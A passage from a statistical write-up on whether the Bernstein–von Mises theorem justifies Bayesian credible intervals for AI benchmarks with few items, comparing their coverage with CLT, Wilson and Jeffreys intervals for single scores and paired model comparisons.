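For right-or-wrong items that each model attempts once, several of the theorem's conditions hold automatically, but independence does not. The results must be independent draws from a single distribution, which on a benchmark means that each item is drawn separately from the same super-population. The items can differ in difficulty, because if an evaluator picks easy and hard items at random from one pool, every result has the same overall probability of being right, which is the true score. Using several questions about the same passage breaks the condition, and so does combining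 different sub-tasks in one benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues advise evaluators to treat each sub-task separately.

The probability model must also be correct, meaning that some value of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of results. If draws are independent, a model for right-or-wrong results almost certainly meets this condition, because it has only one probability to specify. A model for the four-cell table is equally safe. Continuous scores, such as those on TasteVal, require an assumption about their distribution. When that assumption is wrong, the posterior can still become normal, but Bochkina explains that its variance no longer matches the variance of the estimate. The credible interval can then have the wrong coverage however many items there are.

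The classical theorem requires a fixed number of parameters. A single score has one, and a paired comparison has three. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for models that attempt each item several times, gives each item its own set of outcome probabilities. Each new item therefore adds parameters, while more attempts at the same items do not. Boucheron and Gassiat prove a version for tables whose number of cells grows with the sample size $n$, provided that the cube of the number of cells does not exceed $n$ times the smallest cell probability.

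The theorem assumes that the true value lies strictly inside the range of possible values. A true score of exactly 0 or 1 violates this. In the paired table, all four cells need positive probability, so the condition fails if B can never solve an item that A gets wrong. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows that the posterior's limit is not the ordinary normal distribution when the true value is on the boundary.

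Non-singular information means that the distribution of results depends on every unknown in the model and every combination of them. For a single score, the information is never below 4. For the paired table, the determinant of the information matrix is $1/(p_{11}p_{10}p_{01}p_{00})$, which is finite and positive as long as every cell has positive probability. The condition would fail if an evaluator added separate parameters for a model's ability and the benchmark's easiness but the results depended only on their sum, so that no amount of data could separate the two.

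Le Cam's version also requires that enough data can distinguish the true value from every value at least $\varepsilon$ away. For a single score, the evaluator can reject a candidate value whenever the observed score is more than $\varepsilon/2$ from it. By Chebyshev's inequality, this test gives a wrong answer with probability at most $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$, which goes to zero as the number of items $n$ grows.

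Finally, the prior must have a density that is continuous and positive at the true value. Every Beta prior meets this condition for true scores strictly between 0 and 1, but priors on differences can break it. For example, an evaluator might assume that a new model can't be worse than its predecessor and give all negative differences zero probability. If the new model is worse, no data can correct the mistake. If the two are equally good, the true difference lies at the edge of the range the prior allows. Dehaene warns that either situation changes the limit substantially. A prior that gives positive probability to a difference of exactly zero also breaks the condition if the models are equally good.

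### No sample size

The normal approximation can be poor on 30 items even when all of these conditions hold, because the theorem is about the limit as the number of items grows. Dehaene notes that with a fixed number of parameters, the total variation distance typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the number of items should then roughly halve it. An evaluator would need constants to turn this rate into a required number of items, but those constants depend on the unknown true distribution and are hard to estimate.

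*Semiparametric posterior limits* suggests that smooth models generally need roughly several hundred to several thousand independent observations before the theorem's conclusions become valid. Many current benchmarks cannot supply that many. In the paper's simulated example, the posterior looks normal at fairly small sample sizes, but this may be because the data themselves are normal.

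## Whether small benchmarks are large enough for the theorem

For right-or-wrong items, the exact posterior is a Beta distribution, so an evaluator can calculate how far it is from the theorem's normal distribution instead of relying on a general rule about sample size. On 30 items, that distance depends mostly on how many the model gets wrong.

### One wrong answer in thirty

Suppose that a model gets 29 of 30 items right. With a flat prior, the posterior for its true score is $\mathrm{Beta}(30, 2)$, which has a mean of 0.938 and a standard deviation of 0.042. Three 95% intervals for this result are:

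| | Interval | Posterior probability below | Posterior probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credible interval | 0.833 to 0.992 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Normal curve with the posterior's mean and standard deviation | 0.855 to 1.020 | 4.9% | 0 |
| CLT interval | 0.902 to 1.031 | 18% | 0 |

The CLT interval is also the Bernstein–von Mises approximation to the credible interval, but under the flat prior, the probability that it contains the true score is only 82%.

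The total variation distance between this posterior and the theorem's normal distribution is 0.23. They differ most in the probability that the true score is below 0.947, which is 50% under the posterior and 27% under the normal distribution. For a model that gets 15 out of 30 right, the distance is only 0.017, so the two probabilities for any range of scores differ by at most two percentage points.

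The theorem applies equally well to the log-odds, $\log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, because a smooth change of scale makes no difference in the limit. With only 30 items, though, the choice of scale changes the interval substantially, and the theorem gives no basis for making that choice. A normal curve fitted at the peak of the log-odds posterior gives an interval from 0.78 to 0.98 after conversion back to scores, while the CLT interval starts at 0.90.

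### Wrong answers matter more than items

The largest error in the normal approximation usually comes from the cubic term in the log-likelihood, which makes the posterior lopsided. If $z$ is the distance from the observed score in standard errors, that term is

$$\frac{1-2\hat\theta}{3\sqrt{n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}}\;z^3$$

When the coefficient of $z^3$ is small, the cubic term multiplies the normal density by roughly one plus the term itself. The total variation distance is then half the average size of the term. Since $|z|^3$ averages about 1.60 under a normal distribution, the distance is approximately

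$$0.27\,\frac{|1-2\hat\theta|}{\sqrt{n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}}$$

For 29 right out of 30 this gives 0.25, close to the exact 0.23. For a score near 1, $n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)$ is roughly the number of wrong answers, so the error is about 0.27 divided by the square root of that number. For a score near 0, the number of right answers plays the same role. The formula gives these approximate requirements for a distance of 0.05:

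| Observed score | Items needed | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 480 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 2,700 | 27 |

A distance of 0.01 would take 25 times as many items in every row.

Some small benchmarks are therefore large enough. The best agent on FrontierCS 2 passed 58% of 48 tasks, and the posterior for its pass rate is within about 0.02 of normal. A model that gets 29 of the 30 AIME problems right has far too few failures for the normal approximation. The approximation gets worse as models improve beyond a score of one half on a fixed benchmark.

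*Don't Pass@k* recommends sampling more attempts until the credible interval reaches a chosen width. This brings the posterior for those particular problems closer to normal, but it can't substitute for adding problems, because the contest still contains only 30 draws from the population of problems.

Total variation distance is a strict standard because it takes the worst case over all sets of scores. Spokoiny and Panov (2020), in *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein – von Mises Theorem*, prove that the approximation error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ for sets symmetric about the peak of the posterior. The error shrinks faster for these sets because the cubic term adds probability on one side of the peak and removes about as much on the other. Their main result is for normal priors and does not specify the constants.

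When a model gets 24 out of 30 questions right, the total variation distance between the posterior and its normal approximation is about 0.07. The CLT interval, 0.66 to 0.94, still holds 94.4% of the flat-prior posterior, close to the nominal 95%, but the rest is split unevenly, with 5.4% below the interval and 0.2% above it. With 29 out of 30 right, the CLT interval holds only about 82% of the posterior, with 18% below it and none above.

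### Discordant items in a paired comparison

For two models tested on the same items, the number of discordant items matters more than the length of the benchmark. Let $b$ and $c$ again count the items that only A and only B get right, and take a flat prior on the four-cell table. If the models agree on most items, the posteriors for the two discordant probabilities are nearly independent gamma distributions, with shapes $b+1$ and $c+1$ and a scale of about $1/n$. The posterior for the score difference then has a skewness of about

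$$\frac{2(b-c)}{(b+c+2)^{3/2}}$$

The number of items, $n$, does not appear in this formula because it affects only the posterior's width, not its shape. In the running example, with $b=4$ and $c=0$, the skewness is about 0.54, and it would be about the same if the four discordant items came from a benchmark of 3,000 items.

When $b$ and $c$ are equal, the posterior has no skew, but its tails are still heavier than a normal distribution's. Its excess kurtosis, which measures tail weight and is zero for a normal distribution, is about $6/(b+c+2)$.

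When two models agree on more tasks, a paired comparison of their scores is more precise, but the posterior for the difference is further from normal. On the 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with as few as seven discordant tasks, meaning tasks that one model passed and the other failed.

### What finite-sample theorems prove

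Since the classical theorem concerns only the limit, several authors have proved versions with an explicit error for a given amount of data. Fischer, Gaunt and colleagues (2023), in *Normal approximation for the posterior in exponential families*, derive bounds that depend on the observed results. For $s$ right answers out of $n$ and a flat prior on the true score, their bound on the total variation distance is

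$$0.030\;\frac{(n+2)^{5/2}}{[(s+1)(n-s+1)]^{3/2}}\;\mathrm{E}[(\theta^{*})^2]$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the log-odds, measured from the posterior's peak in units of the approximating normal's standard deviation. The expectation is close to 1 when the posterior is close to normal. The bound comes to 0.04 for 15 right out of 30 and 0.52 for 29. For a perfect 30 it is 1.95, which is useless, because a total variation distance can never exceed 1.

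Upper bounds of this kind can be very loose. For 29 right out of 30, the actual distance on the log-odds scale is 0.09, less than a fifth of the bound. However, Fischer and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a related measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Except at a score of one half, this lower bound also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the slow rate is a property of the posterior rather than of the proof.

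*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) studies how large the sample size $n$ must be for the theorem to apply to a model with $d$ unknowns. Earlier proofs required $n$ to be much larger than $d^3$. Katsevich shows that much larger than $d^2$ is enough, apart from a factor that depends on the probability model. Whether $d^2$ is also necessary remains open. A single score has one unknown and a paired comparison has three, so 30 items might seem to satisfy the condition easily.

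The factor that depends on the model spoils this for small benchmarks. For a table of outcome probabilities, the error in Katsevich's bound is of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{n\,\theta_{\min}}}$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest cell. If the weaker model alone solves 1% of items, this expression is 5.5 for a paired comparison on 30 items. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, but an error term of that size guarantees nothing.

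Katsevich also works out an example with explicit constants for a single score on the log-odds scale. The bound requires about 85 items when the score is 0.5 and about 12,400 when it is 0.95, and even then it guarantees only that the total variation distance is below 0.81. This is too weak to show that benchmarks of the usual size are large enough. But direct calculation gives much smaller errors, so having fewer items than the bound requires does not show that a benchmark is too small.

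*Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (Rosa, 2026) takes a newer approach, which bounds the error for one quantity of interest instead of the whole set of unknowns. It does this for linear functions of the probabilities in a histogram, and a paired score difference is a linear function of four such probabilities. The bounds use a distance that compares averages of smooth functions. A function that equals 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it is not smooth, so converting the bounds into a statement about intervals would lose accuracy.

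Rosa also isolates the prior's effect on the posterior's centre. In the running example, the flat prior on the four cells moves the posterior mean from the observed $4/30 \approx 0.133$ to $4/34 \approx 0.118$, about a quarter of a standard error.

### Models that never fail

The normal approximation fails completely when a model's true score is exactly 1. The model then answers all $n$ questions correctly on every benchmark, so the likelihood for its failure rate $\phi$ is always $(1-\phi)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n\phi}$. The log-likelihood is close to a straight line with its maximum at the boundary $\phi = 0$, whereas the theorem requires a parabola with its peak inside the range. With a flat prior, the posterior for $\phi$ is nearly an exponential distribution with mean $1/n$.

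*The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* proves this for a broad class of models. The posterior narrows in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, but the prior's influence does not fade as $n$ grows. If the prior density near zero is proportional to $\phi^{\alpha-1}$, the limit is a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$. A 95% credible interval that starts at zero ends at about $3.0/n$ for the flat prior ($\alpha=1$), $1.9/n$ for the Jeffreys prior ($\alpha=1/2$) and $0.27/n$ for $\alpha=0.05$.

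After 3,000 perfect answers, those upper limits on the failure rate are 0.10%, 0.064% and 0.009%. The flat-prior interval is still eleven times as long as the shortest one, and more data will not change the ratio. An analyst can make the interval as short as they like by choosing a small enough $\alpha$.

When the true failure rate is zero, coverage does not approach 95% either. An interval that starts at zero always contains the true rate, so its coverage is 100%. An equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, which excludes zero, so its coverage is 0%.

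Few real models have a true score of exactly 1, but a nearly saturated benchmark produces the same posteriors. A model that fails on 0.5% of items gets a perfect result on 30 of them 86% of the time, and the posterior after a perfect result has the same exponential shape whatever the true failure rate is. On a larger benchmark, the problem still occurs, but at true scores closer to 1. If the true failure rate is $1/n$, the model gets a perfect result on $n$ items more than a third of the time. The CLT interval then has zero width and misses the true score, so it covers that score less than two-thirds of the time, whether $n$ is 30 or 3,000.

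The same holds for benchmarks that are still too hard, where a weak model may solve nothing. In a paired comparison, the equivalent case is a benchmark with no discordant items. The posterior for the difference has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides.

Adding items of the same kind helps only once failures start to appear. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 28,000 items to reduce the expected distance from normal to roughly 0.05. Harder items would produce failures sooner, but they would measure the model's true score on a different population of problems.

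### Why the theorem cannot justify the replacement

Nobody would consider replacing the CLT interval on a small benchmark if its coverage were good there. This leads to an argument against relying on the theorem:

1. When the theorem's approximation is accurate, the credible interval nearly coincides with the CLT interval.
2. Intervals that nearly coincide have nearly the same fixed-truth coverage.
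3. On few items, the CLT interval's coverage is often too low.

If all three premises are true, the theorem cannot support replacing confidence intervals with credible intervals. When its approximation is accurate, the credible interval has the same poor coverage as the CLT interval. The credible interval may have better coverage when the approximation is inaccurate, but the theorem is no evidence that it does.

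The first premise restates the theorem for right-or-wrong items. There is also good evidence for the claim about low coverage. Besides the 78% coverage on 30 items at a true score of 0.95, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% CLT intervals on 100 items contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true scores drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

The claim that similar intervals have similar coverage is weaker, because coverage jumps when an endpoint crosses the true score. With 40 items and a true score of 0.5, the CLT interval covers the true score 91.9% of the time. For 14 right answers, its upper endpoint is 0.498, which just excludes the true score, while the flat-prior credible interval's is 0.506, which just includes it. The same happens at the lower endpoint for 26 right answers, so the credible interval's coverage is 96.2%. The two methods therefore differ by four percentage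 points in coverage, even though the normal approximation is fairly accurate (the posterior for 14 right answers is within about 0.03 of normal).

This example limits the argument but does not justify relying on the theorem. The four points of coverage come from a difference of less than 0.01 in the endpoints, an error that eventually vanishes under the theorem. An evaluator who knew only that the two intervals were close could not tell which had better coverage. They would have to calculate or simulate the coverage at the relevant sample size, as Bowyer and colleagues did before recommending Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

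Some theorems also cover data too weak to concentrate the posterior on the true value. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves such a result for linear regression, but for average coverage, not the coverage at a fixed true value that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees in the limit.

### Safety in the long run

A defender of the replacement could answer that Bayesian methods are still safe in the long run because they agree with frequentist methods in the limit. Many statisticians value the theorem for a similar reason. Katsevich writes that it justifies Bayesian uncertainty quantification from a frequentist perspective, and that in the limit the two kinds of inference are "two sides of the same coin".

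Under the theorem's conditions, a 95% credible interval's coverage cannot settle at, say, 80% as the benchmark grows, a fault that would rule the interval out for anyone who cared about coverage. But the CLT interval's coverage also approaches 95% at every true score strictly between 0 and 1, so this guarantee is no reason to prefer a credible interval.

A prior can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still give bad credible intervals on a small benchmark. One example is a $\mathrm{Beta}(50, 50)$ prior, which adds 100 pseudo-counts. On a 30-item benchmark, even a perfect result gives an interval from about 0.53 to 0.70, so coverage is zero for a model with a true score of 0.95. Spokoiny and Panov explain that credible sets become unreliable when the squared bias from the prior exceeds the variance of the estimate. With this prior and this true score, the bias exceeds the standard error until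 the benchmark has about 42,000 items.

The theorem describes what happens as a single benchmark keeps growing. It does not apply to a series of separate small benchmarks, which is what an evaluator's long run usually is. If 1,000 evaluators each test a model with a true score of 0.95 on a fresh set of 30 items, about 220 of their CLT intervals will miss that score, and running another 1,000 such evaluations will not lower the miss rate.

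## Why credible intervals can work on few items without the theorem

On 30 items, the flat-prior credible interval covers a true score of 0.95 about 94% of the time, against 78% for the CLT interval. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem cannot explain this improvement, because it implies only that the two intervals converge as the number of items grows. Two better explanations are that credible intervals have exactly the right coverage on average over the prior, however few items there are, and that the usual priors add pseudo-counts, which keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when a model answers every item correctly.

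### Exact coverage on average

Suppose that the true score $\theta$ really is a random draw from the prior $\pi$ and that the probability model for the results $y$ is correct. Let $C(y)$ be the 95% credible interval for results $y$, and let $m(y)$ be the overall probability of those results, averaged over the prior. Then

$$\int P(\theta\in C(y)\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=\sum_y P(\theta\in C(y)\mid y)\,m(y)$$

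$$=\sum_y 0.95\,m(y)=0.95$$

The integral is the prior-averaged coverage. Both sides of the first line give the probability that the interval contains the true score when the score and the results are both random. The left side averages over the possible scores, and the right side over the possible results. The second line follows because a 95% credible interval, by definition, contains 95% of the posterior probability for every result.

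This proof doesn't depend on the number of items, so the result holds even for a benchmark with one item. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.158 to 0.987 if the model gets that item right and from 0.013 to 0.842 if it gets it wrong. These intervals are so wide that they are nearly useless, but their prior-averaged coverage is exactly 95%.

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, give essentially this proof and stress that it needs a correct likelihood. The proof also needs true values that follow the prior. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes a hypothetical laboratory that runs many studies, each with its own true value. It shows that credible intervals have the right coverage across those studies if the prior matches the process that generates the true values, but it calls exact knowledge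 of that process a "fanciful assumption". An evaluator who tests many models is in the same position as the laboratory, and nobody knows the distribution of the models' true scores.

### Coverage at one true score

Harris and Breheny show how far coverage can vary around its average. They take a single measurement whose error has a standard deviation of 1, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An 80% credible interval then covers a true value of 0 about 93% of the time and a true value of 2 only 43%. Values near 2 are rare under the prior, so they hardly affect the average.

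In their setting, a flat prior would make the coverage the same everywhere. It does not do so for right-or-wrong items, as exact calculations for 30 items show:

| True score | Flat-prior credible interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 0.95 | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.98 | 87.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.995 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.9995 | 0% | 98.5% |

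In most rows, the flat-prior credible interval and Wilson's interval contain the true score for the same numbers of right answers. Switching from the CLT interval to the credible interval therefore gives about the same improvement as switching to Wilson's.

The credible interval does worse when the true score is very close to 1. After 30 right answers out of 30, the posterior is $\mathrm{Beta}(31, 1)$, and the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.888 to $0.975^{1/31} \approx 0.9992$. No other result gives a higher upper end, so coverage is zero if the true score is above 0.9992. Coverage also drops to 79% when the true score is just above 0.992, where the interval for 29 right answers ends.

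Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove the averaging result for particle physics experiments but call it "of academic rather than practical interest". They use a flat prior on an event rate that has no upper limit, so very high rates dominate the average, while physicists usually care about low ones. Benchmark scores have an upper limit, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A flat prior puts only 5% of its weight on true scores above 0.95, where all the leading models may be on a nearly saturated benchmark.

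Heinrich and colleagues also argue that average coverage might be enough. The dips in coverage depend on the details of each experiment, so a series of different experiments would rarely hit the same dip every time. They add that most frequentists in their field do not accept this argument. It also applies to benchmarks of different lengths, but not to repeated tests of very strong models on 30 items, where the same dip could recur.

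### Intervals that reach 1

The zero coverage comes from cutting 2.5% off the top of a posterior that is highest at 1. Brown and colleagues avoid this in their Jeffreys interval by extending it to 1 when every answer is right and to 0 when every answer is wrong. With the flat prior, the same rule gives an interval from 0.888 to 1 for a perfect result, and coverage at a true score of 0.9995 rises from zero to 98.5%. Under the flat prior all 31 possible results are equally likely, and only the intervals for 0 and 30 right answers change, so average coverage rises only from 95% to about 95.2%. The dips in coverage at 0.98 and 0.995 remain, because they come from the intervals for 28 and 29 right answers.

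A one-sided interval suits an evaluator who only wants to know how low the true score could be. It puts all of the excluded 5% probability below the interval, so for a perfect result it runs from 0.908 to 1. Heinrich and colleagues prove that in the simplest case, counts of rare events with no background, flat-prior upper limits on the event rate never cover the true rate less often than their stated level. For a benchmark of 30 items, this guarantee is only approximate. When the true failure rate is 9.3%, for example, a one-sided 95% limit covers it 94.7% of the time.

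Another remedy is the highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. For a perfect result, it is the same as the one-sided interval. The highest-density interval raises coverage at a true score of 0.95 from 93.9% to 98.4%, but lowers it at 0.9 from 97.4% to 93.2%. Gains at some true scores must come with losses at others, because this interval also holds exactly 95% of each posterior and so has the same average coverage.

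The endpoints of the highest-density interval also depend on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the density after a perfect result is proportional to $\theta^{31}(1-\theta)$, which falls to zero at 1, so the interval again excludes 1. Brown and colleagues preferred the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval to the highest-density version because it had better coverage and was easier to compute.

### What the pseudo-counts do

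With a $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed score and the prior mean, as Agresti and Hitchcock (2005) explain in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*:

$$\frac{s+a}{n+a+b}=w\,\frac{s}{n}+(1-w)\,\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+a+b}$$

When a model answers all 30 items correctly, the flat prior moves the estimate from 1 to $31/32 \approx 0.97$. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.030, whereas the CLT formula gives a standard error of zero. The prior's pseudo-counts therefore correct both the interval's position and its width. They don't change which model ranks higher on the same number of items, because the posterior mean always rises with the number of correct answers. *Don't Pass@k* proves a similar equivalence of rankings for benchmarks with repeated runs.

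Bayesian methods without pseudo-counts have the old problem. Haldane's prior sets $a$ and $b$ to zero, which leaves the estimate at the observed score. After a perfect result, its posterior has infinite total mass and gives no interval at all. The Bayesian bootstrap puts random weights on the observed results, so it collapses on a perfect result just as the ordinary bootstrap does. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong benchmarks with 15 to 100 items, these 95% intervals did little better than the ordinary bootstrap:

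| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| Jeffreys credible interval | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Wilson interval | 95.3% | 90.8% |

The Jeffreys interval was slightly shorter than Wilson's on average, with a width of 0.202 against 0.209.

Frequentists can add pseudo-counts too. Wilson's interval does so implicitly, and Agresti and Coull proposed adding two right and two wrong answers before applying the CLT formula. In a comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, Malay Ghosh pointed out that the Jeffreys prior, which is highest at the ends, and $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$, which is highest in the middle, seem to work equally well. He wondered whether any Beta prior that pulls the estimate towards the prior's mean would do. The pull has to be light, though, because with a $\mathrm{Beta}(50,50)$ prior the interval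 for a perfect result on 30 items ends at about 0.70.

### Priors chosen for their coverage

A matching prior makes the credible interval's fixed-truth coverage as close as possible to its stated level. In the usual definition, which Ghosh gives, if the posterior puts 97.5% of its probability below $q$, then the true value should fall below $q$ in 97.5% of repeated samples, with an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The requirement is one-sided, so errors above and below the interval can't cancel. Ghosh reports that Welch and Peers proved in 1963 that only the Jeffreys prior meets this requirement when there is one unknown and the data are continuous.

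His intuitive explanation starts with an estimate that is normal with a known, constant variance. In that case, a flat prior gives a credible interval identical to the confidence interval. The variance of a benchmark score depends on $\theta$, but it is nearly constant on the scale $\arcsin\sqrt\theta$. A flat prior on that scale, converted back to ordinary scores, is $\mathrm{Beta}(1/2,1/2)$, the Jeffreys prior.

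Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, describes matching priors as a compromise between the Bayesian and frequentist traditions. Matching priors generally lose one Bayesian advantage on small samples, because a prior chosen for its coverage need not describe what anyone believes.

Whole-number counts limit what any prior can achieve. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites a result by Hartigan that the coverage error of two-sided credible intervals is smaller than a constant divided by $n$. Right-or-wrong items cannot satisfy such a bound at every true score, because coverage still jumps by the probability of one count, which is roughly

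$$\frac{0.058}{\sqrt{n\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

The jump shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. At a true score of 0.5, it is about two percentage points on 30 items and 0.2 points on 3,000. Brown and colleagues note that only methods that add randomness can avoid such noticeable oscillations.

On 30 items, these jumps matter more than the matching property. At a true score of 0.8, the Jeffreys interval lies entirely above the true score 4.4% of the time and entirely below it 2.6% of the time, instead of 2.5% each. Its coverage is therefore 93.0%, compared with 98.4% at a true score of 0.95. At 0.915, coverage drops to 89% because the interval for a perfect result starts at 0.920. Brown and colleagues fix this by starting that interval at the Clopper–Pearson endpoint, 0.884, which raises coverage at 0.915 to 96%.

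The Jeffreys interval does well by frequentist standards because it is almost exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval with a standard correction for excess coverage, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Both the Jeffreys and the flat-prior intervals always lie inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, so they are shorter but lose its coverage guarantee.

### Bowyer and colleagues' experiments

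The main evidence for credible intervals on small AI benchmarks comes from Bowyer and colleagues. For a single model, they drew 100 true scores uniformly from 0 to 1 and, for each score, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They computed every interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly the same coverage, with standard errors of about 0.001 or less.

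The CLT and bootstrap intervals had coverage below the stated level, and even with 100 items the 95% CLT interval reached only 92.5%. They were also wider than their coverage required. Flat-prior credible intervals and Wilson intervals had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals had coverage above it.

The simulation comparing two models on different items drew both true scores uniformly and independently. Coverage of the CLT interval for the difference was again far below its stated level on small datasets, while the credible interval's coverage was close to the stated level at every size. Student's t interval had better coverage than the CLT interval, but at the smallest sizes it was more than one unit wide, which is too wide to be useful for scores between 0 and 1.

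Credible intervals also did well in tests on the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of being right divided by the other's. Intervals from the standard frequentist method, based on Fisher's exact test, contained the true value more often than their stated level, and with three items per model 43.5% of them were infinitely wide.

The credible intervals were certain to succeed in these experiments. The true scores came from the same flat prior that the intervals used, and the simulated results came from the same probability model, so the averaging result guarantees the stated coverage. Only random simulation error or a mistake in the code could have produced a different outcome.

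The first line of the averaging proof holds for any interval, so each method's average coverage in these experiments equals the average posterior probability its intervals contain. With three items, for example, the model is equally likely to get zero, one, two or three right. The CLT interval contains none of the posterior probability when the model gets zero or three right, and 99% of it otherwise, so its average coverage is about 50%. A credible interval contains 95% by construction. The CLT interval's failure and Wilson's success are still informative, because nothing guaranteed either result.

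*Don't Pass@k* cites these experiments to support the claim that flat priors give well-calibrated intervals on fewer than a few hundred data points. The claim holds on average, but the fixed-truth results above show that it is too strong for true scores near 1.

### Tests with other true scores

Bowyer and colleagues addressed the objection about priors by keeping the flat prior for the analysis but drawing the true scores from other distributions. They used $\mathrm{Beta}(10,10)$, $\mathrm{Beta}(100,20)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(20,100)$, which are concentrated around 0.5, 0.83 and 0.17. The mismatch mostly made the credible intervals too wide, and the effect shrank quickly as the number of items grew. Coverage was generally no lower than the CLT interval's and was often better, especially on the smallest datasets.

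They also fixed the true score at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and generated 3,000 datasets for each, with similar results. For a true score of 0.95, exact calculation gives this coverage for 95% intervals:

| Items | CLT | Flat-prior credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 91.4% |
| 30 | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 96.6% |

The credible interval succeeds here, which the averaging result does not guarantee. The Wilson interval has exactly the same coverage at all four sizes, so this coverage does not require a prior.

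None of these tests covers the scores where the flat-prior interval is weakest. On 30 items, the dips begin at about 0.98, but the highest fixed score tested is 0.95, and scores drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(100,20)$ rarely exceed 0.92. The dips matter most for benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved.

For independent comparisons, the fixed-truth tests are more informative than the main experiment because evaluators often compare models that are nearly equal. The main experiment drew true scores uniformly, and two such scores differ by 33 points on average, with only 19% of pairs within 10 points of each other. In the fixed-truth tests, model A's true score was 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and model B's was either the same or lower by 3 or 8 points.

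### Differences between independent scores

Bowyer and colleagues recommend credible intervals for differences on small datasets, but for independent comparisons they did not test the strongest frequentist alternatives. They mention one, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines two Wilson intervals, but set it aside as harder to implement and missing from standard software. Their results show that credible intervals are better than CLT intervals for differences, but not that they are better than the best confidence intervals.

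A simple correction makes the CLT interval much better. *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000) adds one success and one failure to each model's results, then uses the ordinary formula. Agresti and Coull describe the improvement as dramatic, although the corrected interval contains the true difference more often than its stated level when both true scores are near 0 or near 1.

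Agresti and Min (2005), in *Frequentist Performance of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for Comparing Proportions*, tested credible intervals by the stricter standard of fixed-truth coverage. They used Beta priors, normal priors on the log-odds, and priors that link the two proportions to estimate differences, ratios and odds ratios. Coverage could be very poor when the true difference was large, so they recommended a diffuse prior, specifically the Jeffreys prior. With small samples, intervals from more informative priors, and even from the flat prior, tended to perform worse than frequentist intervals based on score tests, which include Wilson's interval.

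Leading models rarely differ by much in score, so the first of these warnings matters less for AI evaluations than in general. The comparison with score intervals matters more, because it removes the main reason to think a small benchmark needs a Bayesian method.

The choice of prior can also decide what an evaluator reports. Suppose that the two models in the running example had faced different items, with A right on 30 out of 30 and B on 26 out of 30. With flat priors, the posterior probability that B is really the better model is

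$$\frac{31\cdot30\cdot29\cdot28\cdot27}{62\cdot61\cdot60\cdot59\cdot58}\approx 0.026$$

This is just over 2.5%, so the equal-tailed 95% interval for the difference, about −0.001 to 0.27, includes zero. With Jeffreys priors the probability is about 1.3%, and the interval excludes zero. Both priors are standard choices for an evaluator who wants the prior to have little influence, and they differ by only half a pseudo-success and half a pseudo-failure per model.

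## Intervals for two models tested on the same items

Most evaluators give both models the same items, so each item falls into one of four cells. In the running example, both models get 26 items right, A alone gets four, B alone gets none, and no item defeats both. Because the B-only cell is empty, the CLT interval is calculated as if B never succeeds where A fails. Better methods, both Bayesian and frequentist, allow for the possibility that such items exist but weren't sampled.

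### A posterior for the four cells

Let $n_{11}$ be the number of items that both models get right, $n_{00}$ the number that both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only A and only B get right. If the prior puts $\alpha$ pseudo-counts in each cell, the posterior for the four cell probabilities is

$$(p_{11},p_{10},p_{01},p_{00})\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(n_{11}+\alpha,\;b+\alpha,\;c+\alpha,\;n_{00}+\alpha)$$

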